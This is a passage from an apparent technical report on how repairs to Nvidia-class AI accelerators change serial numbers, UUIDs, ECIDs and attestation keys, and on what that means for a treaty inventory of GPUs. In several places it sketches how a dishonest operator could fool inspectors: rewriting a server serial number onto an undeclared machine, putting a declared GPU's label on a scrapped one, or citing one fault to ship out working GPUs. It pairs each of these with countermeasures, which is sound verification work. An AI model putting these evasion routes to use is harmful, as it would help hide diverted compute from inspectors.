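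On some servers, the technician has to put together the serial number. In a document with the same title, Lenovo describes a tray that holds two processor boards, each of which is a separate server. The technician reads the serial number on the front of the tray and adds "A" or "B" depending on where the new board sits. A tray numbered AB12CDEF contains servers AB12CDEFA and AB12CDEFB. If someone moved a board to the other side and followed the same rule, its serial number would change even though no part had left the tray.

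Lenovo's practice also appears in an old HP server manual, reproduced in ManualsOnline's *Removal and replacement procedures*. The manual has the technician re-enter the serial number after replacing the system board and warns that the number should match the sticker on the chassis.

Vendors have a good reason to keep a server's serial number the same when its board is replaced. Lenovo customers, for example, look up replacement parts by serial number, and the lookup would fail if the number changed with every new board. But an inspector who reads the number through software sees only what somebody last entered. An operator could write a declared server's number into an undeclared one and present either machine under the same identity. Comparing the number with the ID label would catch a typing error but not a forger who had also copied the label.

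Lenovo's procedure covers only the server's identity and has no step for writing a GPU's serial number. An inventory that lists GPUs individually is therefore much less vulnerable to this kind of rewriting than one that lists servers and assumes each has eight GPUs.

The management controller can change separately. After replacing the system I/O board, Lenovo's technicians update the controller's firmware and restore the server's configuration, which suggests that the controller is on that board. If so, any record of past GPU identifiers on the controller would be lost with the old board, unless someone had saved a copy.

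### A superchip board

All the repairs above require GPUs that can be unscrewed from a baseboard. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB200 superchip instead integrates the GPUs, the Grace processor and its 512 gigabytes of memory into one circuit board. In such a design, one faulty GPU means replacing the entire board, according to TechPowerUp.

Nvidia considered a more repairable design for the next version, the GB300. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would supply each GPU on a separate module, which it called an "SXM Puck," and TechPowerUp relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report of a board with a socket for each GPU. The trade press called the new layout "Cordelia," which Saleem's *NVIDIA's Recent Switch To The Bianca Compute Board From Cordelia* describes as combining two processors with four GPUs. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had returned to the older Bianca board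 after two suppliers had trouble with installation. *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, Tom's Hardware's summary of that report, adds that the return to Bianca rules out replacing individual GPUs.

These are press reports, and Nvidia's public documentation does little to confirm them. Its *DGX GB200 Service Manual* has procedures for replacing power supplies, power-shelf management modules and cache drives, but none for a GPU or a superchip board. The closest procedure from a manufacturer is Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, for a related product with two boards side by side in a tray. The technician takes off the cooling plate and network hardware, then lifts out the left or right board and returns it whole, with the GPUs still attached.

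When one GPU on a GB200 board fails, both GPUs' UUIDs, PDIs and ECIDs change because the healthy GPU is replaced along with the failed one. One or two board serial numbers also change, depending on whether the two GPUs share one. The same happens when both GPUs work but the Grace processor or its memory fails, because that memory is soldered on, according to SemiAnalysis. Since each GPU failure changes two GPU identities, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs on superchip boards would see roughly 800 to 1,600 GPU identities change a year at Delta's replacement rates.

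The operator or vendor may go further and swap the whole compute tray. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists this among the repairs for the company's GB300 rack, and Lenovo's *GPU problems* shows four GPUs in each tray. Swapping a tray because of one bad GPU would therefore change four GPU identities and send three healthy GPUs away.

Those healthy GPUs are the main diversion concern. A returned H100 module is usually unusable until repaired, but a returned superchip board may carry a working B200-class GPU, and a returned tray may carry three. An operator who wanted to divert GPUs could report one real fault and have an apparently legitimate reason to send several working GPUs off site.

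The fixed pairs give inspectors a check that eight separate modules don't. Both GPUs on a superchip board should disappear from the inventory together, since an ordinary repair in the data center can't remove only one. If the baseline inventory recorded which GPUs shared a board, and one of a pair is later missing while the other is still running, either someone has separated them with specialized equipment or one of the readings is wrong or forged.

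Replacing a superchip board may also affect the server's identity. These boards hold the compute tray's main processors, so a technician who replaces one might have to write the tray's serial number onto the replacement, as with an ordinary system board. This depends on where the server maker stores the number. An operator could check by reading the tray's serial number before and after such a repair.

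### Vera Rubin systems

When Nvidia dropped Cordelia from the GB300, press reports said the company still planned to use Cordelia for Rubin, the next generation. The design Nvidia announced in January 2026 looks more like Bianca. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) calls the design's main board the "Strata" module and describes it as the equivalent of the Bianca board, with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera processor.

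The processor's memory now sits in sockets, so a failed memory module should no longer require replacing two GPUs. Nvidia has also moved the network cards to other modules and replaced the tray's internal cables with connectors between boards. Chu and colleagues report that, by Nvidia's figures, this cuts the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. A Strata module should therefore be easier to swap than a Bianca board, which may make whole-board replacement even more attractive to repairers.

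None of these changes makes a single GPU removable on its own. Until Nvidia or a server maker publishes a service procedure, a registry should assume that replacing a failed Rubin GPU also means replacing its neighbor. Rubin will also come in Nvidia's HGX line of eight-GPU servers. If those servers keep each GPU on a separate module, a technician could replace one GPU at a time, and a treaty inventory would have to treat replacements differently in two products that use the same GPU.

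### A package moved to another board

In every repair described so far, each GPU package stays on its original board. A repair shop with the right equipment can also move a package to another board. Suppose board A has burned-out power circuits but a good package, while board B works but its package has failed. The shop can remove B's package and solder A's in its place, making one working accelerator from two failed ones.

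The sticker and the InfoROM belong to board B, so the accelerator has board B's serial number although its silicon came from A. The ECIDs are in the dies, so they move with the package if they survive the heat of the repair. Whether the UUID and PDI move with the package or stay with the board depends on where Nvidia stores them.

If the UUID is in the silicon, the accelerator reports serial number B with UUID A. No earlier list contains that combination, so an inspector who had recorded both numbers for both accelerators would notice the change. If the UUID is on the board, the accelerator reports serial number B with UUID B and looks exactly like the unit whose GPU failed. An inspector could then detect the change only from the ECID or other evidence from the silicon.

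A physical inspection might show whether a GPU package has been replaced. Tom's Hardware read the markings on an early Rubin GPU and found that the manufacturer had packaged it in Taiwan in the 38th week of 2025. Such markings stay with the package when it moves to another board. If the week differed from the one in a baseline photograph, the package must have changed, but a match proves little because many GPUs share a packaging week. The inspector would have to remove the heat sink to see the markings.

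### The repairs compared

In the table, D (documented) means manufacturers' published material shows both which part the technician moves and which part the number identifies. I (inferred) means at least one of these is undocumented. Every entry in the ECID column is inferred because Nvidia doesn't publish how its accelerators use ECIDs.

| Repair | Label and board serial number | GPU UUID and PDI | ECIDs | Baseboard serial number | Server serial number | Position of each GPU |
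|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | One changes (D) | One GPU's change (D) | One GPU's change (I) | Stays (I) | Stays (D) | New GPU takes the old position (D) |
| Baseboard, old modules kept | All stay with their modules (D) | All stay (D) | All stay (I) | Changes (I) | Stays (D) | GPUs may trade places (I) |
| GPU complex | All eight change (D) | All eight GPUs' change (D) | All eight GPUs' change (I) | Changes (I) | Stays (D) | New GPUs take the old positions (D) |
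| System board | All stay (D) | All stay (D) | All stay (I) | Stays (I) | Technician writes the old number onto the new board (D) | All stay (D) |
| Superchip board | One or two change (I) | Both GPUs' change (I) | Both GPUs' change (I) | Does not apply | Technician may have to rewrite it (I) | New pair takes the old positions (I) |
| Package moved to another board | Silicon takes on the receiving board's number (I) | Follow the silicon or stay with the board (I) | Follow the silicon (I) | Stays (I) | Stays (I) | Depends on where the receiving board goes (I) |

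Most of the documented cells are in the first four rows, which cover eight-GPU servers. An inspectorate would have to test the entries in the last two rows on real hardware before relying on them.

### One server, four repairs

Suppose an inspector lists an eight-GPU server in January, and four parts fail over the year. In February the GPU at position 3 fails and a technician replaces the module. In May the baseboard fails. The technician moves the GPUs to a new one but swaps those from positions 5 and 6. In August the system board fails, and the technician enters the server's old serial number but lets the tool create a new server UUID. In November position 8 stops working. Nobody can tell whether the GPU or its socket is at fault, so the vendor replaces the complex.

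The table shows the inventory at the start and after each repair. "G1" stands for one GPU's board serial number and UUID together, because no package changes boards in this example. Bold marks a change.

| Inventory field | January baseline | After module (February) | After baseboard (May) | After system board (August) | After complex (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | G1 | G1 | G1 | G1 | **G10** |
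| Position 2 | G2 | G2 | G2 | G2 | **G11** |
| Position 3 | G3 | **G9** | G9 | G9 | **G12** |
| Position 4 | G4 | G4 | G4 | G4 | **G13** |
| Position 5 | G5 | G5 | **G6** | G6 | **G14** |
| Position 6 | G6 | G6 | **G5** | G5 | **G15** |
| Position 7 | G7 | G7 | G7 | G7 | **G16** |
| Position 8 | G8 | G8 | G8 | G8 | **G17** |
| Baseboard | B1 | B1 | **B2** | B2 | **B3** |
| System board | P1 | P1 | P1 | **P2** | P2 |
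| Server serial number | S1 | S1 | S1 | S1 | S1 |
| Server UUID | V1 | V1 | V1 | **V2** | V2 |

By December, all of the server's original GPUs have been replaced, and it is on its third baseboard and second system board. The server serial number is the only entry that never changed, and it was kept in August only because a technician typed it in. An inventory that listed only servers would show none of these replacements.

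Nine GPUs have left the server, eight of them during a single repair in November. At most two were faulty, so at least seven were working when they left. Those seven or more may have gone back to the vendor.

An inspector who returns the following January will find that all eight GPUs on the old list are gone and eight new ones are in their place. The two annual lists name 16 GPUs, but 17 have been in the server. G9 arrived in February and left in November, so no inspector recorded it. The vendor's receipt for the November complex would list G9 among the returned GPUs and omit G3, which had left nine months earlier. Without the February paperwork, the inspector would find G3 unaccounted for and G9 returned without having been declared.

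## Do identifiers in the silicon survive soldering heat and refurbishment?

When a repair shop moves a GPU package to another board, the ECIDs in its dies should move with it, and they very probably survive the soldering heat. One vendor kept fuse memory near soldering temperature for six weeks and found no defects, whereas soldering takes minutes. Refurbishment is a bigger problem, because a refurbisher can change the label, the firmware and the data on the board without heating anything. Some chip designs also erase or disable secret keys when a chip enters a return state.

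### How a chip holds a number

An eFuse stores a bit as electrical resistance. It starts as a narrow link that conducts well. To program it, a circuit drives a strong current through the link, which heats it and pushes its metal atoms toward one end. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer introduced this method at IBM in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (2002) and reported a large rise in resistance, which makes the bit easy to read. *Characterization and qualification of deep-submicron OTP poly-fuse memory* (Belova, Allman and Tibbitts, 2013) describes a fuse whose resistance rises from 80 ohms to more than a million. A small drift in resistance would not change how such a bit reads, and heat would have to rebuild a conducting path to erase it.

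An antifuse, by contrast, starts as a thin insulating layer, and programming punches a permanent conducting path through it, so heat would have to break that path to erase the bit. On Design & Reuse, a marketplace for chip designs, a vendor promotes an antifuse memory called NeoFuse for AI chips and claims it takes up about a tenth of the area of eFuses with the same capacity. Nvidia doesn't publish how its accelerators store their ECIDs, so an inspectorate can't assume they use eFuses.

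Flash and EEPROM, the rewritable memories common on circuit boards, store each bit as electric charge trapped behind an insulator. The charge leaks away over many years, and faster when the memory is hot. Nvidia's InfoROM is flash, so the board serial number is very probably stored this way.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a chip derive a number from tiny manufacturing differences whenever it needs one, instead of storing the number. The most common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell has two nearly identical halves, and when the power comes on, the slightly stronger half determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Thousands of cells together produce a pattern characteristic of the chip. Some cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one start to the next, so the pattern never repeats exactly. Heat can't erase a PUF, but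 it could shift the balance in some cells.

### What rework does to a package

To move a package to another board, a technician first bakes the original board to drive out moisture, then warms it from below and blows hot gas at the package until the solder under it melts. The technician lifts the package off, cleans away the old solder and melts new solder balls onto the package's contacts, a step called reballing. Finally, the technician places the package on the receiving board and heats it again to join the two.

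The temperature limits come from IPC/JEDEC's *Moisture/Reflow Sensitivity Classification for Nonhermetic Surface Mount Devices* (2014), a standard from two electronics industry bodies. It mainly covers moisture inside a package, which turns to vapor during soldering and can create enough pressure to separate the layers or crack the package.

For lead-free solder, the standard rates packages at 245 °C if they are at least 1.6 mm thick and larger than 2,000 mm³. A package 50 mm square and 3 mm thick has a volume of 7,500 mm³, so large GPU packages belong in this class. The solder melts at about 217 °C, and the package may spend 60 to 150 seconds above that temperature in each cycle, with no more than 30 seconds near the peak.

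Rework can be hotter than the original assembly, because hot gas heats the top of the package more than the solder joints beneath it. IPC/JEDEC therefore expects these packages to tolerate rework at up to 260 °C within eight hours of baking or dry storage, unless the manufacturer states that its component doesn't support this. Manufacturers and customers can also agree on their own criteria for specialized components, so Nvidia's limit for a GPU package could be lower.

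The number of heating cycles may be a tighter constraint than the temperature. The standard's test puts each sample through three cycles, and *Soldering Profile*, from the chipmaker Microchip, allows a component at most three. If each step heats it fully, a transplanted GPU package goes through at least four (the original assembly, the removal, the reballing and the refitting), which exceeds Microchip's limit.

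These limits protect the package more than the data in it. A sample fails the IPC/JEDEC test if it cracks, warps too much or stops working electrically, and it needs further evaluation if its layers separate. Rework is therefore more likely to make an accelerator's ECID unreadable than to change it.

### Fuses at soldering temperature

In the largest published test with an exact count, Belova and colleagues stressed 3.9 million programmed fuses from three production lots at 125 °C and 150 °C for up to 2,000 hours, and no bits failed. That result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of at most about 0.8 per million fuses. If failures are independent, fewer than one in 5,000 identifiers of 256 bits would have a wrong bit after the same treatment. But the test temperatures were about 100 °C lower than in soldering, and the fuses came from a 0.25-micrometer process, which is decades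 older than the one used to make an H100.

Two tests came much closer to soldering temperature. Attopsemi (2018), which sells fuse memory, reported holding it at 250 °C for 1,000 hours on a 22-nanometer process. The company found no defects in tens of millions of fuses and only very minor changes in resistance. By comparison, four soldering cycles add up to at most ten minutes above the solder's melting point. Park, Kang and colleagues (2011) at Samsung also stored programmed fuses at 250 °C and found that their resistance improved, because the heat made a nickel-silicon compound grow in the link.

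Attopsemi has a commercial interest in the result, and it tested the fuses on the wafer, so the test did not cover damage from a package warping or cracking. The result also applies only to fuses programmed within Attopsemi's specifications. Even so, the test lasted so much longer than a repair that the ten-degree difference between the test temperature and the highest permitted rework temperature is unlikely to matter.

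A badly programmed fuse is the more plausible weak point. Belova and colleagues found that some fuses had only partly blown, and that a thinner metal film made this much rarer. Ang, Tumakha and colleagues (2007), at the chipmaker Xilinx, reported that "well-programmed" 65-nanometer fuses retained their data well under heat. Zhao, Zhao and Chien warn in *Reliability investigations on the programming currents of 28nm metal e-Fuse* (2017) that hot storage or repeated temperature swings may change a fuse's resistance and shape. If a fuse's resistance started close to the threshold between 0 and 1, it could cross it.

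Unprogrammed fuses matter too, since an ECID depends on which links are intact as well as which are broken. Park, Iyer and colleagues (2006) reported in *Reliability Qualification of CoSi2 Electrical Fuse for 90Nm Technology* that IBM's 90-nanometer fuses were stable in both states. The main risk to an intact fuse is electrical. Xilinx's engineers found that the read current has to stay below the level at which metal begins to move, or reading could start to program the fuse.

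None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, and fuses behave differently depending on their material and size. Manufacturing gives a better reason to expect an accelerator's fuses to survive. If Nvidia's dies follow the usual practice, the factory writes their ECIDs at wafer test, so every accelerator has already been through soldering with its ECID in place. Chips also use the same kind of memory for settings they need to work, such as lists of faulty memory cells and their substitutes. If one pass through the soldering oven often corrupted fuses, manufacturers would see many new accelerators fail. Rework adds a few more passes at a similar temperature.

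Error checking reduces the risk further. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-center chips, adds eight check bits to each 64-bit block of fuse data it loads, according to CHIPS Alliance, the group that maintains it. It also compares the data with a stored digest, a short value computed from the original contents. With these checks, a damaged fuse would probably cause an error instead of changing the accelerator's identity undetected.

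### Heat and the serial number on the board

Data in flash and EEPROM should also survive a repair. Microchip's *Data Retention* projects that far fewer than one in a million of the company's parts will lose data over 20 years at 85 °C, or over 100 years at 25 °C. That projection doesn't cover soldering temperatures, but *The effects of repeated refresh cycles on the oxide integrity of EEPROM* describes a screening step that does, in which another manufacturer, Tekmos, baked microcontrollers containing EEPROM at 260 °C for 24 hours before mounting them on boards. Tekmos would be unlikely to use this as a routine screen if it expected good parts to lose their data. However, the paper is mainly about wear from refresh cycles, so it is only indirect evidence on soldering.

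The InfoROM is also mostly safe from the heat. It is on the board, and hot-gas rework is meant to melt only the solder under the package the technician is moving, so the receiving board should keep its serial number.

### Unclonable functions after heat and aging

Researchers measure a PUF's reliability by the share of bits that differ from an earlier reading of the same chip. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) found that 3% to 5% of bits differed in commercial memory chips from Cypress Semiconductor. The researchers characterized ten of these chips in detail. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) found that about 6% of bits differed at room temperature on three microcontroller boards, with 262,144 cells read on each.

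These error rates would be low enough to recognize a chip. In a 256-bit pattern, a 6% error rate changes about 15 bits, while two unrelated chips should differ in about 128. A secret key requires a lower error rate because a single wrong bit produces a different key, so designers discard unstable cells and add error correction. In the Cypress experiment, restarting the memory about 50 times and dropping the cells that changed cut the error rate to 0.05%, which the researchers still considered too high for cryptography on its own.

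The readings get noisier as the chip warms. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) tested 14 boards of each of two microcontroller types, taking 50 readings per board at each temperature. Both types were most reliable when cold, and at 50 °C one was almost twice as noisy as the other. The error rate of one chip model is evidently a poor guide to the exact rate of another, even within the same product family.

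Aging has a modest effect. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) took about 175 million measurements over two years and found that the number of changed bits rose by 19.3%, a relative increase that would turn an error rate of 5% into about 6%. The researchers, who worked for the PUF company Intrinsic-ID, concluded that accelerated tests in ovens had overstated the damage. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that microcontroller bits selected for stability had error rates of 1% under normal conditions, 1.33% when hot and 1.67% after aging.

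Some drift could even help an inspector. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* proposes using it to recognize old chips that dealers sell as new. The researchers aged their boards at 80 °C for 48 hours, which they equate to 22 days of normal use. If a similar method worked on accelerators, it might show that a supposedly new replacement GPU had already spent a year in another data center.

The reports on these five experiments don't mention heating a chip to soldering temperature, and all five experiments used microcontrollers or small memory chips. Several experiments used chips that were already soldered to boards at the first reading, so they can't show whether a fingerprint taken before soldering would still match afterward. A fingerprint might survive soldering, because the aging that the researchers studied occurs mainly in powered transistors, and technicians solder chips with the power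 off. But bending a large package onto a new board might shift some cells. To find out, an inspectorate would have to fingerprint a batch of real accelerators, have a shop rework them and compare the readings. That test requires accelerators with a PUF that outsiders can read, and it isn't clear that any exist.

### What refurbishment can change

A refurbisher may update the firmware, replace a scratched label and rewrite the board's InfoROM. New firmware normally doesn't change the identifiers. A new label and a rewritten InfoROM could give the accelerator a new serial number and erase its record of past use. The GPU UUID could also change if it is stored on the board. The ECIDs would stay the same, since altering fuses to encode a chosen number generally takes laboratory work on an opened package and is likely to leave traces.

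Assigning a new serial number during refurbishment could confuse a registry even if everyone is honest. Suppose a vendor repairs a returned H100, gives it a new serial number and ships it to another customer. The registry would list the same silicon twice, once as a returned GPU and once as a new one. An inspectorate would need to ask Nvidia whether its refurbishers ever assign new serial numbers, and whether Nvidia keeps a record linking the old number to the new one.

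### Chips that erase their secrets

A secure chip usually has a plain identifier, which anyone with access may read, and a secret key, which it uses to prove that the identifier is its own. A return or debug state can remove the key but leave the identifier. Nvidia doesn't publish enough detail to tell what its accelerators do, but two open designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, show how such states work.

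Caliptra is more relevant to AI accelerators. Version 2.0 of its specification (Open Compute Project, 2025) names AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors and includes data-center GPUs in its scope. It lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using the design, but no Nvidia product.

In Caliptra, the manufacturer writes an encrypted secret seed into the fuses. At each cold start (from fully off), the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the device key and immediately clears the seed from its working memory. The manufacturer certifies the public half of the key, and that certified identity can't be renewed. Separate fuses hold a 128-bit serial number, which Caliptra includes in the certificates it generates.

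When an engineer opens debug access, Caliptra clears the secrets it has loaded. The seed remains in the fuses, so the original identity should return after the engineer closes debug access and cold-starts the chip. Until then, an inspector shouldn't expect a normal proof of identity. NCC Group (2023), a security company that reviewed Caliptra, listed a requirement that certificates issued under debug should not lead back to the vendor-signed identity.

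CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a state called RMA, which marks the end of a chip's working life. Fuses record the transition, so nobody can reverse it. Moving a chip into RMA from normal production use requires both a secret token and access to a physical pin. The manufacturer can also ship chips in a variant of the production state that rules out RMA.

*Device Life Cycle* describes a similar state in OpenTitan, an open security-chip design that Caliptra's life-cycle controls build on. Before the chip enters RMA, its hardware erases everything the owner stored in flash. The chip also derives its keys partly from its current state, so after the transition it produces different keys and can't re-create the old ones. This prevents a manufacturer from using a returned chip to impersonate its former owner.

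The last state is Scrap, which disables the processor and every other normal function. In Caliptra, this also erases the secrets in the fuses. The 128-bit serial number should survive, because CHIPS Alliance places it in a section of the fuses that isn't marked secret. But it may not be readable, because a scrapped chip leaves only one test port open, for checking the chip's state.

An inspector could probably read the ID of a scrapped OpenTitan chip through its test port alone, although the documentation doesn't explicitly state this. OpenTitan stores a 256-bit device ID in one-time-programmable memory and exposes it through the life-cycle controller's registers. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the test port reaches the same registers as software does.

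| State | Secret keys | Plain identifier | Can the chip return to service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug, Caliptra | Cleared from working memory; the seed stays in the fuses | Stays in the fuses | Yes, after a cold start |
| RMA, Caliptra | Presumably unavailable, because debug access is open | Stays in the fuses | No |
| RMA, OpenTitan | Chip can't re-create the old keys | Stays in one-time-programmable memory | No |
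| Scrap, Caliptra | Erased from the fuses | Probably stays, but may be unreadable | No |
| Scrap, OpenTitan | Disabled | Probably readable through the test port | No |

The RMA state is different from the ordinary RMA process, in which a customer sends back a failed part. A vendor can accept a returned GPU, replace a burned-out power circuit and resell the card without putting the chip into the RMA state. If the chip works like these two designs, the vendor must avoid that state to resell it, so a refurbished accelerator should still have its original device key.

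A Caliptra chip has a few spare fuses that its owner can program to make the chip derive a new owner-level key beneath the permanent one. OCP designed this mainly for buyers of new chips, and warns that a second-hand buyer may not be able to program any of these fuses. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a resale procedure in which the old owner wipes any secrets and unlocks the chip for the next owner, while the manufacturer's identity stays in place. A registry should record the manufacturer's identity, since an owner-level key can change for legitimate reasons.

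In Caliptra, a chip can enter the scrap state without a token, nobody can reverse the change, and the test port reveals it afterward. An operator could therefore scrap a returned GPU's chip in front of an inspector to show that the GPU will never run again. The operator couldn't use this state to hide a working GPU, because a scrapped chip can't compute.

### Memory faults and dead dies

A faulty memory stack can't be replaced like a memory module in a server. Thousands of connections, much finer than the solder balls under the package, join the HBM stacks to the base they share with the compute dies, and resin usually fills the gaps. Replacing a stack would require equipment like that used to assemble the package, and would risk destroying the good dies beside it. Operators instead rely on repairs inside the chip, such as substituting spare rows or, on some Nvidia GPUs, repairing a memory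 channel by fuse. These repairs don't change which dies are in the package, so the compute dies keep their ECIDs.

If a factory did replace a memory stack, the compute dies would keep their ECIDs and the new stack would have its own. A registry that identified an accelerator by every die in its package would record this as a new accelerator, but one that used only the compute dies would not.

A failed compute die may still have its ECID in its fuses, but reading it requires power and some working circuits. If the GPU has only stopped responding to the server, an inspector may still be able to read the ECID through the management controller or the test port. If the board's power circuits have burned out, a repair shop could move the package to a working board and read the ECID there. If the die itself has shorted or cracked, neither method is likely to work.

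If one die fails in a package with two compute dies, such as a B200, the other die's ECID still identifies the package, provided that die responds and someone recorded both ECIDs together while both dies worked.

As a last resort, a laboratory could open the package and examine the fuses under a microscope, since programming physically changes them. That would destroy what was left of the accelerator, and doing it for every dead GPU in a large fleet would be expensive. The inspector would usually have to rely on the label, the package markings and records from before the failure.

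A dishonest operator could exploit this by buying a burned-out H100 for scrap, putting a declared GPU's label on it and presenting it as the failed unit, while the declared GPU runs somewhere else. The label would match the inventory, and no one could read the identifier in the die to expose the swap.

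## Can a repaired chip prove which chip it is?

An Nvidia GPU from the H100's generation or later can prove which chip it is by signing a message with a secret key in its silicon. The key should stay with the package through any ordinary repair, and even through a move to another board, which would give the GPU a new serial number. But a GPU can sign only while it works, so this method is much better at identifying replacement GPUs than failed ones.

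### Why a signature is better evidence than a serial number

Serial numbers, UUIDs and PDIs aren't secret, so an operator with an altered driver can pass off one GPU as another by copying an entry from the inventory.

A signature is harder to fake because the GPU signs messages with a private key that never leaves the chip, so the operator doesn't know the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so an inventory can list every GPU's public key without helping a forger.

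Nvidia states that it burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and uses the matching public key to make a certificate for that GPU. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) drew on patents, talks and experiments with Nvidia's open driver code to piece together how the H100 uses this private key. According to the patents, only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

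Nvidia's manuals don't specify whether the UUID belongs to the silicon or the board, but a key in the GPU's fuses clearly belongs to the silicon. If a repair shop moved package A to board B, the GPU would report B's serial number and sign with A's key. Soldering heat is unlikely to damage the key, for the same reasons it is unlikely to damage an ECID. If it did, the GPU's signatures would no longer match its certificate, but the GPU wouldn't take on another GPU's identity.

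### Attestation step by step

Nvidia designed attestation for customers who rent GPUs and don't want the cloud provider to see their data. Before sending anything confidential, the customer checks that the GPU is genuine and properly configured. An inspector could use the same procedure to check an inventory. As Gu and colleagues describe it for the H100, it works like this:

1. The verifier, a program that the inspector trusts, sends the GPU a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
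2. The GPU puts the nonce into a report with 64 measurement records. Each record contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioning authority, the individual device and the attestation key. The device key signs the last of these. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
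4. The verifier asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of acceptable measurements for the GPU's driver and startup firmware, and compares them with the report.

In practice, the verifier checks the certificates before it requests the report, but the order doesn't affect the result.

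Without the nonce, an operator could save a signed report, sell the GPU and present the saved report at every later inspection. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for attestation results requires a nonce with at least 64 bits of randomness. That allows about 18 quintillion values, far too many for an operator to collect a signed report for each in advance.

The procedure scales to whole servers. Intel (2026) offers a verification service that accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request, so an inspector could check 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers with 12,500 requests. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs gives each GPU one identity, rather than one for each compute die, although a B200 has two dies. If only one die holds the device key, a fault in that die could leave the GPU unable to identify itself even if the other die still worked.

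### Which GPU is it, and is it in an approved state?

The signature and certificates show which GPU produced the report, while the measurements show whether its firmware and configuration match values that Nvidia has approved. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for these in an attestation result. "ueid" holds the GPU's universal entity ID, and "measres" records whether the measurements matched.

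A further field gives one overall result for the whole request. Intel recommends this as the main field for pass-or-fail decisions, which makes sense for a customer with confidential data. In an inventory, it would throw away useful evidence, because a GPU can prove its identity and still fail on a measurement. An inspector should read the fields separately:

| Signature and certificates | On the inventory? | Measurements | What the inspector can conclude |
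|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Match | A declared GPU answered, and its state is approved |
| Valid | Yes | Don't match | A declared GPU answered, but its state needs an explanation |
| Valid | No | Match | A genuine but undeclared GPU answered |
| Invalid | Unknown | Not reliable | The report doesn't identify any GPU |
| No report | Unknown | None | The GPU may be dead, absent, too old or in the wrong mode |

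The third row gives the inspector a reliable identity for a new GPU, but no information about what happened to the old one.

The inspector also has to connect the new kind of identity to the old ones. Version 1 of Nvidia's attestation results included the GPU UUID, but the field lists for versions 2 and 3 have only the ueid. The IETF didn't design ueids to be printed on devices, so the inspector can't expect to find one on the label either. An inventory should record the ueid, UUID and board serial number together at the baseline inspection.

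### A memory repair that made genuine GPUs fail

An undated advisory from Nvidia describes a repair that changes an attestation result without replacing any part. It applies to certain GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If diagnostics run before a return find a faulty channel in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, they can program fuses that permanently disable the channel. The GPU then works normally, and the customer doesn't have to send it back.

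The repair alters the hardware configuration that the GPU measures for its report. Drivers before r550.127.05 did not recognize the new values as valid, so genuine GPUs failed attestation with a "measurement mismatch" error. Nvidia lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. It says the failures aren't a security vulnerability and tells customers to upgrade. The verifier uses the driver version to find the list of acceptable measurements, and the list for the newer driver probably allows for disabled channels.

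For an inspector, this is the reverse of a module replacement. No part has left the server and the GPU is in its old position, but it fails a check it passed last year. An inspector who treated every failure as tampering would wrongly accuse operators who had repaired their GPUs as Nvidia intended.

A dishonest operator could also blame a memory repair for a failure caused by altered firmware. The inspector can test this excuse by having the operator install a newer driver and repeating the attestation. If the GPU still fails, the problem in Nvidia's advisory is probably not the cause. Knowing which measurements differ would also help, since a disabled memory channel shouldn't change the hash of unrelated firmware. Version 1 of the results from Nvidia's remote verifier listed mismatched records.

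The advisory is about the GPU's state and doesn't mention its serial number, certificates or device identity. The device key very probably stays the same, because the errors concern measurements rather than certificates and the remedy is a new driver. An inspectorate could confirm this by comparing a GPU's device certificate and ueid before and after such a repair.

It is less clear whether the attestation key stays the same. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this key from measurements that include certain security fuses. If those fuses include the memory-repair fuses, the repair would produce a new attestation key, which the GPU would certify with its unchanged device key. A registry that used the attestation key as the GPU's identity would wrongly record the repaired GPU as a new one. The registry should store the public key from the device identity certificate instead.

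That mistake would be easy to make with the format that engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed for combined processor and GPU results. The proposal, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes a field for the attestation public key in the GPU's part of the result. Its sample result for a Blackwell GPU attaches the ueid to the GPU's security processor and lists the fuses and hardware configuration as separate items. This arrangement is sensible for repairs, because a changed fuse doesn't affect the entry for the device's identity.

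In the same sample, the verifier found no reference values for the fuses or some of the firmware, yet the GPU still receives the positive status "affirming." The values are only illustrative, but they show that a positive status does not necessarily mean the verifier has checked every fuse.

Repairs to a GPU's computing circuits could also change its measurements. Nvidia's software appears to track these repairs as well as memory repairs. An nvidia-smi log from May 2026, included in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Volatile Uncorr. ECC*, has separate fields for pending "channel" and "TPC" repairs (a TPC is a group of computing cores).

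### Boards with identities of their own

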